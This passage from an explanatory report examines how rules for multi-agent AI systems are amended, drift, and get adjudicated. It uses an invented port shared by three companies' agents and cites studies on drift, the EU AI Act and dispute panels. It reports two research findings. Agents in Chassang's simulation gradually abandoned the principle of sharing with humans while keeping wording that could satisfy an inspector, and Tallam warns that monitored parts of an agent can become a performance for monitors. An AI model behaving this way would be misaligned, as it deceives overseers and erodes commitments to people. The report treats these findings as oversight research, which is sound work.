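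Rollback can conflict with the ban on widening authority. Suppose the port cuts the limit from 60 minutes to 45 and the booking system then starts to malfunction for unknown reasons. Returning to the old version would lengthen bookings while the facts were unconfirmed, which the ban forbids. The port can keep the new limit and restore the old software only if its engineers have stored the two separately.

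### Unamendable rules and the founders' mistakes

People who write an unamendable rule cannot know what their successors will learn. Suppose the port's founders made the 60-minute limit unamendable because no ship then needed longer. Ten years later, a typical ship takes 80 minutes to unload, so it has to book twice and hope that nobody takes the second slot. All three companies want to change the limit, but they can't. Rules for AI agents may become outdated much sooner than rules for people, because the agents' abilities and the ways companies use them change within months.

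Defenders of protected cores usually reply that a core should be small, contain no policies of this kind, and protect whatever lets people correct mistakes, such as a member's vote or its right to be heard. This is a good reason to leave out the 60-minute limit, but founders can also make mistakes about procedure. The United States Constitution protects each state's equal vote in the Senate unless that state consents to lose it, even though California now has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming. People's views on whether that protection is a mistake or a fair condition of joining depend partly on which state they live in.

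Suber argues that the founders never had the power to bind their successors absolutely. A later generation can repeal a supposedly unamendable rule if enough people and officials accept the repeal. In *Amendment by "Inalienable Right to Alter or Abolish Government"*, Suber starts from an older form of this idea, the Declaration of Independence's claim that the people have a right to replace a government that has become destructive of their rights.

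This reply is less comforting when software enforces the rule. A court may respond to a change in public opinion, but a booking program will keep rejecting 80-minute bookings however many people have stopped accepting the limit. Somebody has to replace the program, and without an agreed procedure that will be whoever has access to the server. The port would do better to state from the start that the agents cannot change its core but the three companies can replace it together. Under Article 146, Germany's Basic Law similarly ceases to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

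That arrangement still lets any one company keep a bad rule in place by refusing consent. A regular review, say every two years, would at least make the company defend its refusal. The port could also give each protected rule an expiry date, but this suits a protected number better than a protected vote, because a member that wanted to end the protection could wait and refuse to renew it.

### When authority can only shrink

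A rule that authority may only shrink prevents amendments from granting too much, but cuts can accumulate until they block useful work. Suppose the port cuts its berth limit by a tenth after every accident and can never raise it. After four accidents the limit is about 39 minutes, and a ship that needs 40 can no longer unload within one booking. After ten it is 21 minutes. Each cut may have been reasonable, but the port cannot reverse any of them, even when it learns that a faulty crane caused the accidents. Its members will then be tempted to ignore the limit or make informal exceptions, which bypass every check on amendments.

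Separating delegation from amendment is part of the answer. The subset principle protects grantors down a chain of agents at any one time, but it does not require a grantor's own rules to shrink from one year to the next. If the federation has authority over the berths, it can issue a new, wider grant through its normal procedure.

Sempf's requirements mostly avoid the ratchet when read this way. The ban on widening lasts only until the facts are confirmed. The limit on contracts compares each amendment with the original terms, so two members can still reverse a cut. If the port instead compared each amendment with the latest version, every cut would become permanent.

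A temporary ban can still last a long time if somebody benefits from the uncertainty. C prefers short bookings, so it could dispute every sensor reading and keep the berths officially unconfirmed for months. The port could set a 48-hour deadline and have an inspector settle the facts if the enclaves have not. C should not choose the inspector.

Emergencies are harder because they may call for wider authority just when the facts are least certain. If a fire breaks out on the quay, the agent that controls the tugs may need to move all three companies' ships before anyone knows how far the fire has spread. Under a strict ban, the port could not give it that authority until the facts were clear. The companies can prepare by writing a limited emergency power into the rules, with a named holder and an automatic end after, say, six hours. The tug agent could then use authority it already had, without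 anyone having to amend the rules during the fire.

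## How small changes add up to a large departure from the original rules

Amendments that each look small and pass every check can add up to a large departure from the baseline, one that nobody agreed to. This departure is called drift. To limit it, the port needs a way to measure how far apart two sets of rules are.

### Measuring the distance between rules

Artikis treats the possible sets of rules as points in a metric space, where any two points have a distance between them. The distance from a point to itself is zero, and distance is the same in both directions. Going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. This last condition, called the triangle inequality, makes it possible to calculate how far a series of small changes can move the rules from the original set.

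To build such a measure, a designer lists the parts of the rules that can change, puts the possible values of each part in order, gives each part a weight and chooses a formula for combining them. The port might use these:

| Changeable part | Possible values, in order | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Berth limit | 45, 60, 75, 90 or 120 minutes | 0.7 |
| Enclaves that must consent to an amendment | One, two or three | 0.1 |
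| Order of the queue | First come, first served; perishable cargo first; largest ship first | 0.2 |

A simple formula counts how many places each part has moved along its list, multiplies by the weight and adds up the results. If rᵢ(x) is the place of part i in rule set x, and wᵢ is its weight, the distance is

d(x, y) = Σ wᵢ |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y)|

Suppose the port starts with a 60-minute berth limit, three required consents, and first come, first served. Raising the berth limit to 75 minutes moves one part by one place, a distance of 0.7. Cutting the required consents from three to one moves another part by two places, a distance of only 0.2. A ban on amendments larger than 0.5 would block the extra 15 minutes but allow a change that lets carrier A rewrite every rule alone. With equal weights, the cut in consents would count as twice the size of the increase in the berth limit.

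This can happen without anyone intending it. An engineer might weight each rule by how often agents use it, which would give the consent rule almost no weight, because agents consult it perhaps once a year but consult the berth limit hundreds of times a day.

Counting places in a list can also misstate the size of a change. Moving from 90 minutes to 120 counts as one place, the same as moving from 60 to 75, although it adds twice as much time. The three ways of ordering the queue have no natural ranking, so the distance between them depends on their order in the list. It would be safer to count any change of queue order as the same size.

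The distance also depends on the formula. An amendment that moves all three parts by one place has a distance of 1.0 if the port adds up the changes, but 0.7 if it counts only the largest one.

Distance also doesn't measure whether a change is good, so Artikis evaluates a proposal by both its distance and its effect on the system's utility.

### Step limits and anchored limits

*PreSage-MS* (Carr, Artikis and Pitt, 2009) describes a simulation platform that uses this kind of space to rule out both unacceptable moves and unacceptable points. This distinction matters for drift. A step limit restricts moves by capping how far one amendment may take the rules from their current state, while an anchored limit restricts points by capping how far the rules may ever be from a fixed baseline.

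Suppose the port has a step limit of 10%. The first amendment can raise the berth limit from 60 minutes to 66, the second to 72.6, and so on. After ten amendments it can be

60 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 156 minutes

although no amendment added more than about 14 minutes.

Under Artikis's procedure, a proposal that nobody objects to takes effect without a vote. The customs broker C might understandably have let each increase through. Suppose each one adds two hours a year to C's waiting time, and opposing one takes four hours of its staff's time. If C looks only a year ahead, objecting always takes more time than it saves, so C never objects and ends up losing 20 hours a year.

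An anchored limit of 25% would keep the berth limit between 45 and 75 minutes, however many amendments the port adopted. After two increases of 10%, the berth limit would be 72.6 minutes, so a third increase could add at most 2.4 minutes.

Step limits are still useful, because an anchored limit alone would let the port jump from 45 minutes to 75 in one vote. They work best with a limit on how often the rule can change. Agents that can vote every few minutes could take ten steps in an afternoon, but if the port can amend the rule only once a month, those steps take ten months and people have time to notice.

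### How nesting widens the gap

Now suppose the federation, the enclaves and their teams may each change the berth limit by up to 25% from the tier above. The federation raises it from 60 minutes to 75, A raises it to about 94, and one of A's teams raises it to about 117. Each has stayed within 25% of the tier above, but the team can hold a berth for almost twice as long as the baseline allows. Under the same federation limit of 75 minutes, one of B's teams could have a limit of about 42 minutes.

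The subset principle for delegation would stop the limit from rising at each tier, but not from shrinking. It also gives little guidance on rules where neither direction of change is clearly more permissive. For example, a longer notice period before a ship moves restricts the ship that is leaving and helps the one that is waiting.

The port can stop small changes from adding up by measuring every tier from the same baseline, so that teams also have to stay between 45 and 75 minutes. Even then, enclave A can settle on 75 minutes and enclave B on 45. Both are within that range, but they differ by 30 minutes, half the original limit, and the shared calendar may no longer work. A federation that needs its members' rules to fit together should also limit how far those rules can differ from each other.

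The general bounds are:

| Restriction | Largest possible departure | At the port |
|---|---|---|
| n amendments, each at most e from the one before | n × e, or (1 + e)ⁿ − 1 if e is a percentage of the current value | Ten steps of 10% reach 156 minutes |
| Any number of amendments, all within r of the baseline | r | A limit of 25% allows 45 to 75 minutes |
| k tiers, each at most r from the tier above | k × r, or (1 + r)ᵏ − 1 if r is a percentage | Three tiers at 25% reach 117 minutes |
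| Two enclaves, each within r of the same baseline | 2r between the two | 15 minutes each way makes 30 minutes |

The plain sums follow from the triangle inequality, because the direct distance from start to finish cannot exceed the total length of the steps. Percentages compound, so the upward bound is larger for them. These bounds are all worst cases, and ten amendments in different directions may leave the port's rules close to the originals.

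### Drift that leaves the text unchanged

Even if the port never changes the wording of the 60-minute rule, its agents can also come to follow a different rule in at least four ways.

- **Reinterpretation.** One agent decides that tying up the ship does not count towards the 60 minutes. Others later leave out casting off and waiting for a crane, and ships end up occupying berths for 85 minutes.
- **Stale precedents.** A precedent is a past ruling that later cases follow. The port once ruled that refuelling did not count, when it took five minutes. It now takes 25, and agents still rely on the ruling.
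- **Changed memory.** An agent keeps notes from earlier jobs. Dozens of notes about customers who were pleased with a late departure may change how it treats the limit.
- **Replaced models.** A company moves its agents to a newer model and keeps their instructions as they were.

In each case the distance between the old text and the new one is zero. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, separates actual drift from observable drift. The framework divides an agent into five layers that can change: its original training, the later training that shapes its conduct, a written self-description, its memory, and any updates to the model's internal parameters during use. Actual drift between times t₀ and t₁ is the weighted sum of the changes in all five:

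D = Σ αₗ dₗ(t₀, t₁)

Here dₗ is the change in layer l, and αₗ is that layer's importance for safety. Observable drift is the change overseers can see, which may be only in the agent's self-description, some logs and its visible behaviour. The danger is that actual drift grows much faster than observable drift. Overseers can easily read and restore a self-description, but changes to memory or the model itself are harder to interpret and undo.

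Tallam tested one part of this with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its original self-description stressed caution and uncertainty, and an edited version favoured quick, decisive answers. The agent then stored memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Finally, Tallam restored the cautious description but left the memories in place. A larger model scored the answers to five tasks, such as whether to approve a supplier's contract, for how strongly they showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 after the edit and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that remained was therefore

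(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The memories were the only designed difference between the restored agent and the original, so they probably explain the result. In that case the repair was incomplete, and the port would have to restore memory along with instructions. The evidence is thin because there were only five tasks, and models from one company both gave and scored the answers. An agent that remembers users asking for speed may also just be giving them what they want.

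A follow-up pilot used two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and measured how far each of 240 answers was from the original agent's answer to the same task. Answers remained far from the originals after the description was restored, but answers under the edited description with no added memory were about equally far away. No condition restored the description and also cleared the memory. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot distinguish the lasting effect of memory from the effect of any change to what the model reads.

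Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence on replaced models in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*. They put ten dilemmas to 27 models from six families, in 21 wordings and with the options in both orders. In one dilemma, a user who has had a bad day at work wants a resignation letter immediately, and the model can either write it or first take the user through the consequences. Newer versions gave less weight to the user's autonomy than older ones in five of the six families, more weight to equity in five, and more weight to safety in four.

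Some of the changes were large. In low-stakes dilemmas, the oldest DeepSeek model tested chose autonomy in 18 of 27 usable trials, and the newest chose it in 1 of 35. Grok moved the other way in high-stakes dilemmas, from 0 of 41 to 15 of 37. Mitic and colleagues measured how models behave by default, so a company's own instructions might cancel much of the difference. But if the port lets an agent overstay "when safety requires it", a company's agent could start applying that phrase differently as soon as the company upgrades its model.

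Little is known about how quickly such changes build up in working systems. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives figures from a simulation of 847 workflows, which compared each workflow's later behaviour with its first 20 interactions. A stability index combined 12 measures, including how consistently agents chose their tools and how often they agreed. Task success was 87.3% in stable workflows and 50.6% in those that had drifted. These figures depend on the assumptions built into the simulation, so the port cannot use them to predict what will happen in its own system. Part of the comparison is also circular, because Rath reports that workflows with a poor index needed more human corrections, which the index already counts.

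Rath's index has the same weakness as the port's weights. The rate of human correction is one of three measures in a group that carries a weight of 0.20. If the stability score for that rate fell from 1 (perfect stability) to 0 while every other score stayed at 1, the index would still be about 0.93. The index signals drift only below 0.75, so people could be correcting the agents far more than before without triggering a signal.

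### Principles that weaken under competition

Random changes might partly cancel out, but competition can push them in one direction. In *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026), agents run 100 farms, half growing barley and half hops. Two farms have to trade to make beer, and each then decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Every round, 40 farms close and new ones replace them. A farm that invests more is more likely to acquire a new farm and pass on its constitution, a short list of principles in ordinary words.

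The agents also revise these principles after every round. Their instructions are to keep existing principles unless they can merge them without losing information. Each round, there is also a 25% chance for each farm that the model will write one principle from scratch, using only that farm's latest results. A constitution can hold up to ten principles of up to 50 words each.

Chassang compared four starting constitutions, running each one ten times for 100 rounds. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made all the decisions. Under three of them, farms were supposed to send at least half of their beer to humans. Under the fourth, they were supposed to send half if their trading partner also promised to share, and 30% otherwise.

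| Starting constitution | Beer sent to humans | Completed trades |
|---|---|---|
| Share, and trade with anyone | 13.93% | 99.08% |
| Share, and refuse partners that do not | 21.64% | 91.80% |
| Also refuse partners that are not selective themselves | 26.68% | 76.27% |
| Adjust sharing and refusals to what others do | 33.00% | 76.52% |

The percentages of beer are averages over whole runs. By rounds 80 to 100, farms that began with any of the first three constitutions were sending humans only about 6% of the beer. Farms usually abandoned the principles gradually, by weakening them, making them conditional, or replacing them with notes about which seeds grew best. Many late constitutions still mentioned humans, so an inspector who checked only that the principle was there might have approved them.

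Refusing to trade with selfish farms slowed the decline but also reduced output. Farms under the third constitution made about 13,000 units of beer on average, against about 17,000 under the first, and humans received hardly more than under the second. In Chassang's mathematical model, a farm that shares and also refuses most partners does badly once it is in a minority, which may explain why strict refusal fails in the long run. When strict farms give away half their beer and a population of ten farms can switch between strict and selfish types only by rare mutations, the strict type prevails about 0.2% of the time.

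The adjustable constitution did better because it required less when few others shared. The comparison is still fairly weak evidence for any particular rule, since the differences in total beer sent to humans were only borderline significant (p of about 0.05). To save money, Chassang chose a high rate of closures and rewriting, so the speed of the decline cannot be generalized to real systems. The main runs also do not separate the effects of revision from those of selection.

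A port could unintentionally create similar pressure. Suppose A copies the instructions of whichever agents move the most ships, and some of its agents lose time because they release berths early when B is waiting. After a few rounds of copying, few agents will still release berths early, even though nobody voted to end the practice. An anchored limit might help. If the baseline share in Chassang's game were 50%, a limit of 25% would forbid any revision that lowered the share below 37.5%. Chassang did not test such a limit, and it would work only if something outside the competing farms enforced it.

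### When accumulated change becomes a "substantial modification"

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must go through a conformity assessment, which establishes whether it meets the Act's requirements, before its provider puts it on the market. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system goes on learning after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count.

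The test resembles an anchored limit because it compares the changed system with what the provider originally assessed. On that reading, a hundred small adjustments could together amount to a substantial modification even if the latest one was trivial. But the definition leaves this unsettled because it refers to "a change" in the singular and includes no measure of how far the system has moved from the original.

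Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, place the drift of working agents at the boundary between adaptation the provider anticipated and substantial modification. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if nobody can trace their drift. A provider that cannot reconstruct what changed cannot show that it planned the change or that the change did no harm. They also report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on changes in behaviour while a system runs. The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

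An agent that only books berths would probably not be high-risk, but Nannini and colleagues classify agents that screen job applicants as high-risk. Suppose C uses one to rank candidates for inspection jobs, and the provider's assessment covered yearly updates to the list of qualifications. The agent also remembers whom C's managers hired, and over two years it starts to rank older applicants lower. No single memory caused this, so it was never obvious when to order a new assessment. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. It could be hard to decide whether C modified the system by using it normally or the provider did so by supplying an agent that learns this way.

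### Comparing the remedies

The port could treat its anchored limit as a budget, with each amendment using some of the permitted distance. It should count the current distance from the baseline, not the sum of all changes. Otherwise, changing a rule from 60 minutes to 75 and back would use up 30 minutes of the budget and leave the rule where it was, and members would hesitate to correct a mistake. Members also share the budget, so if A and B use it all on longer bookings, C may have none left for a change to the inspection rules. Separate budgets for separate parts of the rules would prevent this and make it harder for badly chosen weights to hide a change.

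Expiry dates put the burden on those who want to keep a change. If every increase in the berth limit lapsed after six months, A would need to win the vote again to keep it. If A lost, the limit should return to the baseline, because returning only to the previous amendment could leave the port with nine of its ten increases. But renewals easily become routine, especially for agents that can process hundreds of them without effort.

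With periodic re-adoption, the members vote once a year on the rules as a whole. They choose between 60 minutes and 156, whereas each separate vote covered only a few more minutes. The port has to decide in advance what happens if the vote fails. If the current rules stay in force, members who gained from the drift can keep their gains by refusing to agree. Restoring the baseline gives that advantage to members who prefer the old rules, which seems fairer when nobody ever approved the whole change, but it could disrupt bookings that depend on the newer rules.

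None of these remedies detects drift in how agents apply the rules when the text stays the same. To detect it, the port needs snapshots, which are dated records of both the rules and its agents' behaviour. Tallam recommends recording baseline profiles of behaviour, comparing agents with them periodically and raising an alert when the cumulative deviation grows too large. The port could write 50 test bookings and record which ones its original agents accept. If the agents decide one more case differently each month, a comparison with the previous month always shows a change of 2%, which looks like noise. After nine months, a comparison with the original answers shows a change of 18%.

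A full snapshot would also include past rulings, the agents' memories and the version of each model. The port should store the original answers too, because a supplier may withdraw the old model. Agents or their developers may adapt to the test cases they know about. Tallam warns that closely monitored parts of an agent can become a performance for the monitors. The port could keep some cases secret and replace a few each year, as long as it ran the new ones on the old agents first.

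Snapshots only reveal drift, and somebody still has to correct it. Rath simulated a method that adds examples from the baseline period to an agent's instructions, with more examples as drift increases. It reduced drift by 70.4%, and combining it with two other methods reduced drift by 81.5% but used 23% more computing. So far there is no reason to rely on either drift figure. In the simulation, a coordinator with one layer of specialists also did better than deeper hierarchies, which would matter for nested groups if it held for real agents.

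The most sensible combination for the port is probably an anchored limit on the text, a yearly vote on the whole text, and test bookings to check whether behaviour follows it. Expiry dates are better suited to temporary measures, such as longer bookings while a crane is under repair.

### Why the baseline matters, and who may reset it

A critic could object that the baseline deserves no special treatment, because a rule is not right just because it came first, and many good institutions developed through small changes that nobody planned as a whole. Chassang's results partly support this objection, since the constitution that adjusted to circumstances preserved more sharing than the stricter ones.

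The baseline is a useful point for measuring later changes, even if it was wrong, because it is the last version that the people with authority knowingly accepted as a whole. If the three companies compare 156 minutes with 60 and choose 156, they have made an authorised revision. The same limit is an unnoticed departure if it was reached because nobody added up the steps, or because the agents' reading of the rule shifted. The adjustable constitution in Chassang's game has the authorised kind of flexibility, because its author included the conditions for adjusting it from the start.

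A series of ten valid votes is harder to judge. Each increase was approved, so A can reasonably argue that the total was too. The strength of this argument depends on what the voters knew. If every ballot showed the original limit and the running total, and the companies had authorized the agents to go that far, then the port revised its rule gradually and there is little to object to. But if each ballot showed only the latest 10% increase, the voters approved ten small changes without ever considering the total change. Showing the total change from the original limit on every ballot would take almost no effort and would prevent many of these disputes.

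An anchored limit also needs a way to reset its baseline, or it becomes an unamendable rule. The power to reset the baseline should belong to whoever had the authority to adopt it. At the port, that means the three companies acting together, not the agents whose amendments the limit restrains. If the agents could reset the baseline by the same vote that changes the berth limit, the anchored limit would become a step limit with larger steps. They could go from 60 minutes to 75, declare 75 the new baseline, and continue to about 94, 117, 146 and 183. Five rounds would triple the berth limit, and each would comply with the 25% rule.

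Resetting the baseline should therefore be at least as hard as adopting it was, and the companies should see the total change before they decide. They should also keep the earlier baselines on record and publish how far the rules have moved from the first one, because rules can drift through a series of authorised resets too. The AI Act's procedure works similarly. A new conformity assessment gives the provider a new reference point, but only after the system is checked against the Act's requirements, which did not change when the system did.

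In a nested group, each tier should reset only its own baseline. A's owners can reset the baseline for A's internal queue, but resetting the shared berth limit requires all three companies. A reset in one tier can still affect another. If enclaves may depart from the federation's baseline by up to 25%, moving that baseline from 60 minutes to 75 shifts their permitted range from 45–75 minutes to about 56–94. If B had settled on 50 minutes, it would then be in breach without having changed anything, so a reset should come with notice and time to adjust.

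## Who decides when rules conflict

The port's rules can give two companies opposite answers even when nobody has changed them. Suppose three of carrier A's agents have booked berth 2 back to back, for 60 minutes each, to unload a ship full of fruit. After the first hour B's ship arrives, and B asks for the berth. The companies may be arguing about any of three things:

- **What a rule means.** A reads the 60-minute limit as applying to each agent's booking. B reads it as applying to each ship's stay.
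- **Which rule applies.** Suppose B is right about the limit. A then points to another port rule, which lets a ship with perishable cargo finish unloading. Both rules are valid, and they conflict.
- **Who has authority to decide.** A wants its own dispatcher to rule, because the ship is A's. B wants the port's registrar to rule, and the registrar is currently one of C's agents.

Clearer wording would settle what the limit means, and a priority rule would settle whether fruit ships are exempt. But neither helps B's ship unless somebody has the authority to apply it. The port should therefore agree on an adjudicator before any dispute starts, when no company knows which side it will be on.

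### Priority rules and where they disagree

Lawyers have three standard rules for choosing between conflicting laws. A higher law prevails over a lower one, a specific law over a general one, and a later law over an earlier one. If the fruit exemption appears only in A's internal rules, the federation's limit prevails because it is the higher law, and B gets the berth.

Now suppose the federation itself adopted both rules. It adopted the fruit exemption in 2024 and, in 2026, a new limit that bars ships from staying longer than 60 minutes "for any reason". The rules have the same rank, so the first test doesn't help. The exemption is more specific, which favours A, but the limit is later, which favours B.

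Courts often let the older, specific rule stand because they assume that lawmakers who pass a general rule do not mean to disturb a special arrangement they never mentioned. However, the words "for any reason" suggest that the port did mean to end all exemptions. A fixed order of priority cannot settle this dispute, because the answer depends on what the general rule means.

Software also needs a way to tell which rule is more specific. Sempf (2026), in *The Arbitration Patterns*, counts the conditions and limits attached to each grant of authority and gives priority to the grant with more of them. A program can do this easily, but company A could exploit it by adding "on weekdays, at berths 1 to 4, for ships under 300 metres" to its rule, which could win the count without making the rule fit the case any better. A safer test would be whether every case under one rule also falls under the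 other. That test gives no answer when the rules only partly overlap, as with a rule for fruit at any berth and a rule for any cargo at berth 2.

Ranking rules by level has a similar gap. In Ghoroghi's office building, the 28°C ceiling and a cap on peak power are both entrenched rules. On a hot enough afternoon, staying under the ceiling could take more power than the cap allows. Ghoroghi leaves how to order such rules as an open research question, and asks only that the ordering be explicit and open to challenge, not hidden in code.

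### Combining two verdicts

Sometimes each enclave applies its own rules correctly and they still disagree. Suppose A approves a night inspection of its ship and C refuses it. There are four basic ways to get a single answer:

| Method | Result here | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | Refused | Either enclave can block useful work |
| Either may approve | Approved | Agents seek out the more lenient enclave |
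| One defers to the other | Approved if C defers to A, refused if A defers to C | Nobody protects the interests of the one that defers |
| One has priority for a class of cases | Refused if C has priority on inspections | The enclaves argue about which class a case belongs to |

Sempf keeps the first method as the default, and gives one organisation priority where its expertise matters most. A bank's fraud team, for example, might prevail on risk decisions even when they affect payments. The same contract can use different methods for different kinds of case. Before applying any method, Sempf's software checks whether someone has flagged the relevant facts as unconfirmed, and halts if so. Sempf says the software is deployed, but this is a developer's account of their own system.

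The port also has to decide how to treat an enclave that has no rule on a matter. Sempf equates the rule that both must approve with "deny-overrides", a setting in XACML, a standard language for access rules, but the two differ in this case. Under deny-overrides, A's approval is enough as long as nobody refuses. Sempf's own definition requires explicit consent from every enclave, so a night inspection could not go ahead until C had adopted a rule for it.

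### What six approvals cost

Requiring every approval looks cautious, but the refusals add up. Suppose an inspection needs approval from A's team, A's company, the berth operator, the federation, C's company and C's team. Each of these six gates passes 95% of acceptable requests. If their mistakes are independent, the share of acceptable requests that passes all six is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

Each gate wrongly refuses one request in 20, but together they wrongly refuse about one in four. For 95% of requests to pass every gate, each gate would have to pass about 99.1%.

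Whether this is worth it depends on what the gates keep out. Suppose each also lets through 5% of harmful requests:

| Rule | Acceptable requests approved | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| One gate alone | 95% | 5% |
| All six must approve | 74% | About 1 in 64 million |
| Any one may approve | Almost 100% | 26% |
| Four of six must approve | 99.8% | About 1 in 12,000 |

Requiring four approvals out of six is a good compromise when all the gates judge the same question, such as whether a request is genuine. It works badly when each gate protects something different. If only C's gate checks for banned goods and the others check the timetable, a request could pass with four timetable approvals even though C's gate rejected it.

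The figures also hold only if the gates make mistakes independently. Gates that run on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, their mistakes are identical, so six gates pass 95% of acceptable requests and 5% of harmful ones, just as one gate would. The port would then avoid refusing more acceptable requests, but it would also get no added protection from the other five gates.

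### Who decides how far the decider's power extends?

Suppose the port appoints an outside adjudicator for disputes about berths. The adjudicator then rules on the order in which A unloads its own ships, because that order affects how long A needs a berth. A objects that its internal queue is outside the adjudicator's authority. If the adjudicator decides this objection, it sets the limits of its own power. If A decides it, A can escape any ruling by calling the matter internal. A second adjudicator could decide, but somebody would have to set the limits of its power too.

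Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced this problem with European law. A trading company had lost a deposit because it did not export all the maize its licence covered, and it argued that the European deposit rule violated its constitutional rights. The European Court of Justice had already upheld the rule and decided that national constitutions could not affect the validity of European law.

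In *Solange I* (1974), the German court accepted European law only conditionally. It would keep checking that law against German basic rights as long as ("solange") the European Community had no comparable catalogue of rights adopted by a parliament. It still upheld the deposit rule.

By 1986 the court was satisfied with how the European Court protected basic rights. In *Solange II* it reversed its presumption and said it would not carry out such checks as long as that protection remained generally equivalent to Germany's. In a 2000 case about banana imports, it added that a complainant must show a general decline in European protection, not just one bad ruling.

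The port could copy this arrangement. A might accept the adjudicator's rulings as long as it hears both sides, gives reasons and excludes anyone with a stake in the case. These conditions concern how the adjudicator works, because if A obeyed only the rulings it thought correct, it would be judging every case itself. A should also have to show a general failure before it withdraws, so that it cannot leave just because it lost a case.

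The *Solange* decisions left open who has the final say on whether the conditions still hold, and both courts claim it. In 2020 the German court declared that a European Court judgment on the European Central Bank's bond purchases went beyond that court's powers and did not bind Germany. The case concerned the division of powers rather than basic rights, but the underlying conflict was the same. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany and closed them within months, after the German government gave assurances that it recognised the primacy of European law, but neither court withdrew its claim.

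Courts can tolerate this partly because they act slowly and rarely use their reserved powers. The German court took 12 years to move from the first *Solange* decision to the second, but an agent could withdraw its acceptance immediately after an unwelcome ruling. The port could require 30 days' notice of withdrawal, let the companies rather than the agents decide whether to withdraw, and make withdrawal apply only to future disputes. It would also need common conditions for acceptance, because if A, B and C each wrote their own, a ruling might bind A but not B.

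### Recording and reusing a ruling

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) follows an invented dispute from complaint to precedent. A bank's compliance agent holds back a €340,000 payment to a Brazilian commodity trader because of a damaging news article from March 2023. The bank's rule tells the agent to flag any such report from the previous 36 months, even if the problem has since been resolved. The trader's lawyers complain that the problem in the article has been resolved.

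Three people have 72 hours to decide: a compliance officer from the bank, a neutral examiner appointed by the network, and a specialist authorised by Singapore's financial regulator. They read a record of the agent's reasoning and find that the agent applied the rule correctly. But they find the rule too strict, so they approve the payment unanimously and recommend an exception for resolved problems. A registry stores the ruling and its reasons where later panels can find them. The bank adopts the exception after a 48-hour review and several automated checks.

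The panel thought the agent had applied the rule correctly but set the rule aside anyway, which goes beyond interpretation. If a later panel follows the precedent before the bank acts, it will be using an exception that nobody has yet adopted. A federation that wants to separate rulings from amendments should say whether a panel may waive a rule in one case, and whether the waiver sets a precedent.

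The panel also had to check the article's exact date. The agent screened the payment on 11 March 2026, so an article from the first ten days of March 2023 would have been more than 36 months old. The rule would then not have applied, and there would have been no reason to change it.

An adjudicator needs to know which facts mattered in a ruling to reuse it safely. Suppose the port lets a fruit ship stay 40 minutes longer because its cargo would have spoiled in the heat. That reason does not cover a ship with refrigerated fruit, but a program that searched past rulings for the word "fruit" might apply the ruling anyway. The record should therefore include the facts, the version of the rule, the reasons, who decided, which enclaves the ruling binds and whether it is still in force.

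*Governance by Design* (2026) calls for a similar registry to keep interpretation consistent, a structured appeals process, and a human panel for escalated cases. Someone would still have to build these institutions.

Appeals need a rule about whether a ruling takes effect while the appeal is pending. If A keeps the berth until its appeal is over, it can win in practice by appealing every ruling, because its ship will have finished unloading by then. The port could enforce rulings at once and have B compensate A if the appeal succeeds. That works for a delayed ship but not for destroyed cargo, so an order to destroy cargo should wait until the appeal is decided. Someone other than the original adjudicator should hear the appeal.

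Overruling a precedent takes more than marking it as revoked in a registry, since agents may have copied it into their memories or built next week's schedule on it. The registry should notify every agent that has looked up the precedent. The port might honour existing bookings and apply the new ruling only to later ones, so that agents that relied on the old ruling in good faith do not lose out. Precedents also need regular review, because they can become outdated without anyone challenging them.

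### Why a party should not judge its own case

A could honestly believe that the berth limit allows its bookings, and a company more easily believes a reading that benefits it. Even if A decides correctly, B has good reason to doubt the decision and may stop obeying. The danger is greater with AI agents, because a company can write its interests into its agent's instructions, where the other side cannot see them.

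The bank's compliance officer in Ruan's example has a similar conflict of interest, since the complaint is against the bank. The officer's vote didn't change the outcome, because the panel voted three to none, but it could have decided a split vote. The bank could let the officer explain its rules to the panel without giving the officer a vote.

Drawing judges by lot does not remove the problem in a small federation. Suppose the port picks three of its 27 agents at random to hear B's complaint against A. A's nine agents would hold at least two of the three seats in

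732 / 2,925 ≈ 25%

of draws, and so would B's. Half the time, one of the parties would control the panel. Excluding both leaves only C's agents, which all answer to one company that is also waiting for berths. The port would have to bring in people or agents from outside.

### Separating rule-making, execution and judgment

Ruan's wider proposal is to stop any one agent from planning, carrying out and evaluating all of its own work. One branch makes the rules, another acts within them and a third judges the results. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) assigns these tasks to different kinds of actor. Agents write the rules for particular tasks as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain (a shared record that no single party controls). Ordinary software carries out the contracts, and people settle disputes. Every agent has a human owner who bears the penalties.

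They also require judging panels to have at least five members, and recommend seven. No member may judge a case involving an agent linked to their own principal, or be the only one to approve more than two decisions of the same type in a row. Every member must put down a deposit, which two-thirds of the panel can take as punishment.

Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough of the panel would cost 67% to 80% of a project's value, and they consider bribery irrational at that price. On a panel of five, a briber would have to pay four members a fifth of the project's value each. But someone who could capture the whole value would still keep a fifth of it. Ruan and Zhang also assume that no member would accept a bribe smaller than their deposit, but a member who saw only an even chance of being caught might accept half that amount.

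A more basic problem is that the panel can amend the constitution as well as freeze agents and impose sanctions, so the judges can change the rules that limit them. The separate review in Ruan's banking example is safer, because the panel there only recommends a change. Ruan and Zhang also acknowledge that their design has no defence left if the judges are compromised and most of the agents are hostile.

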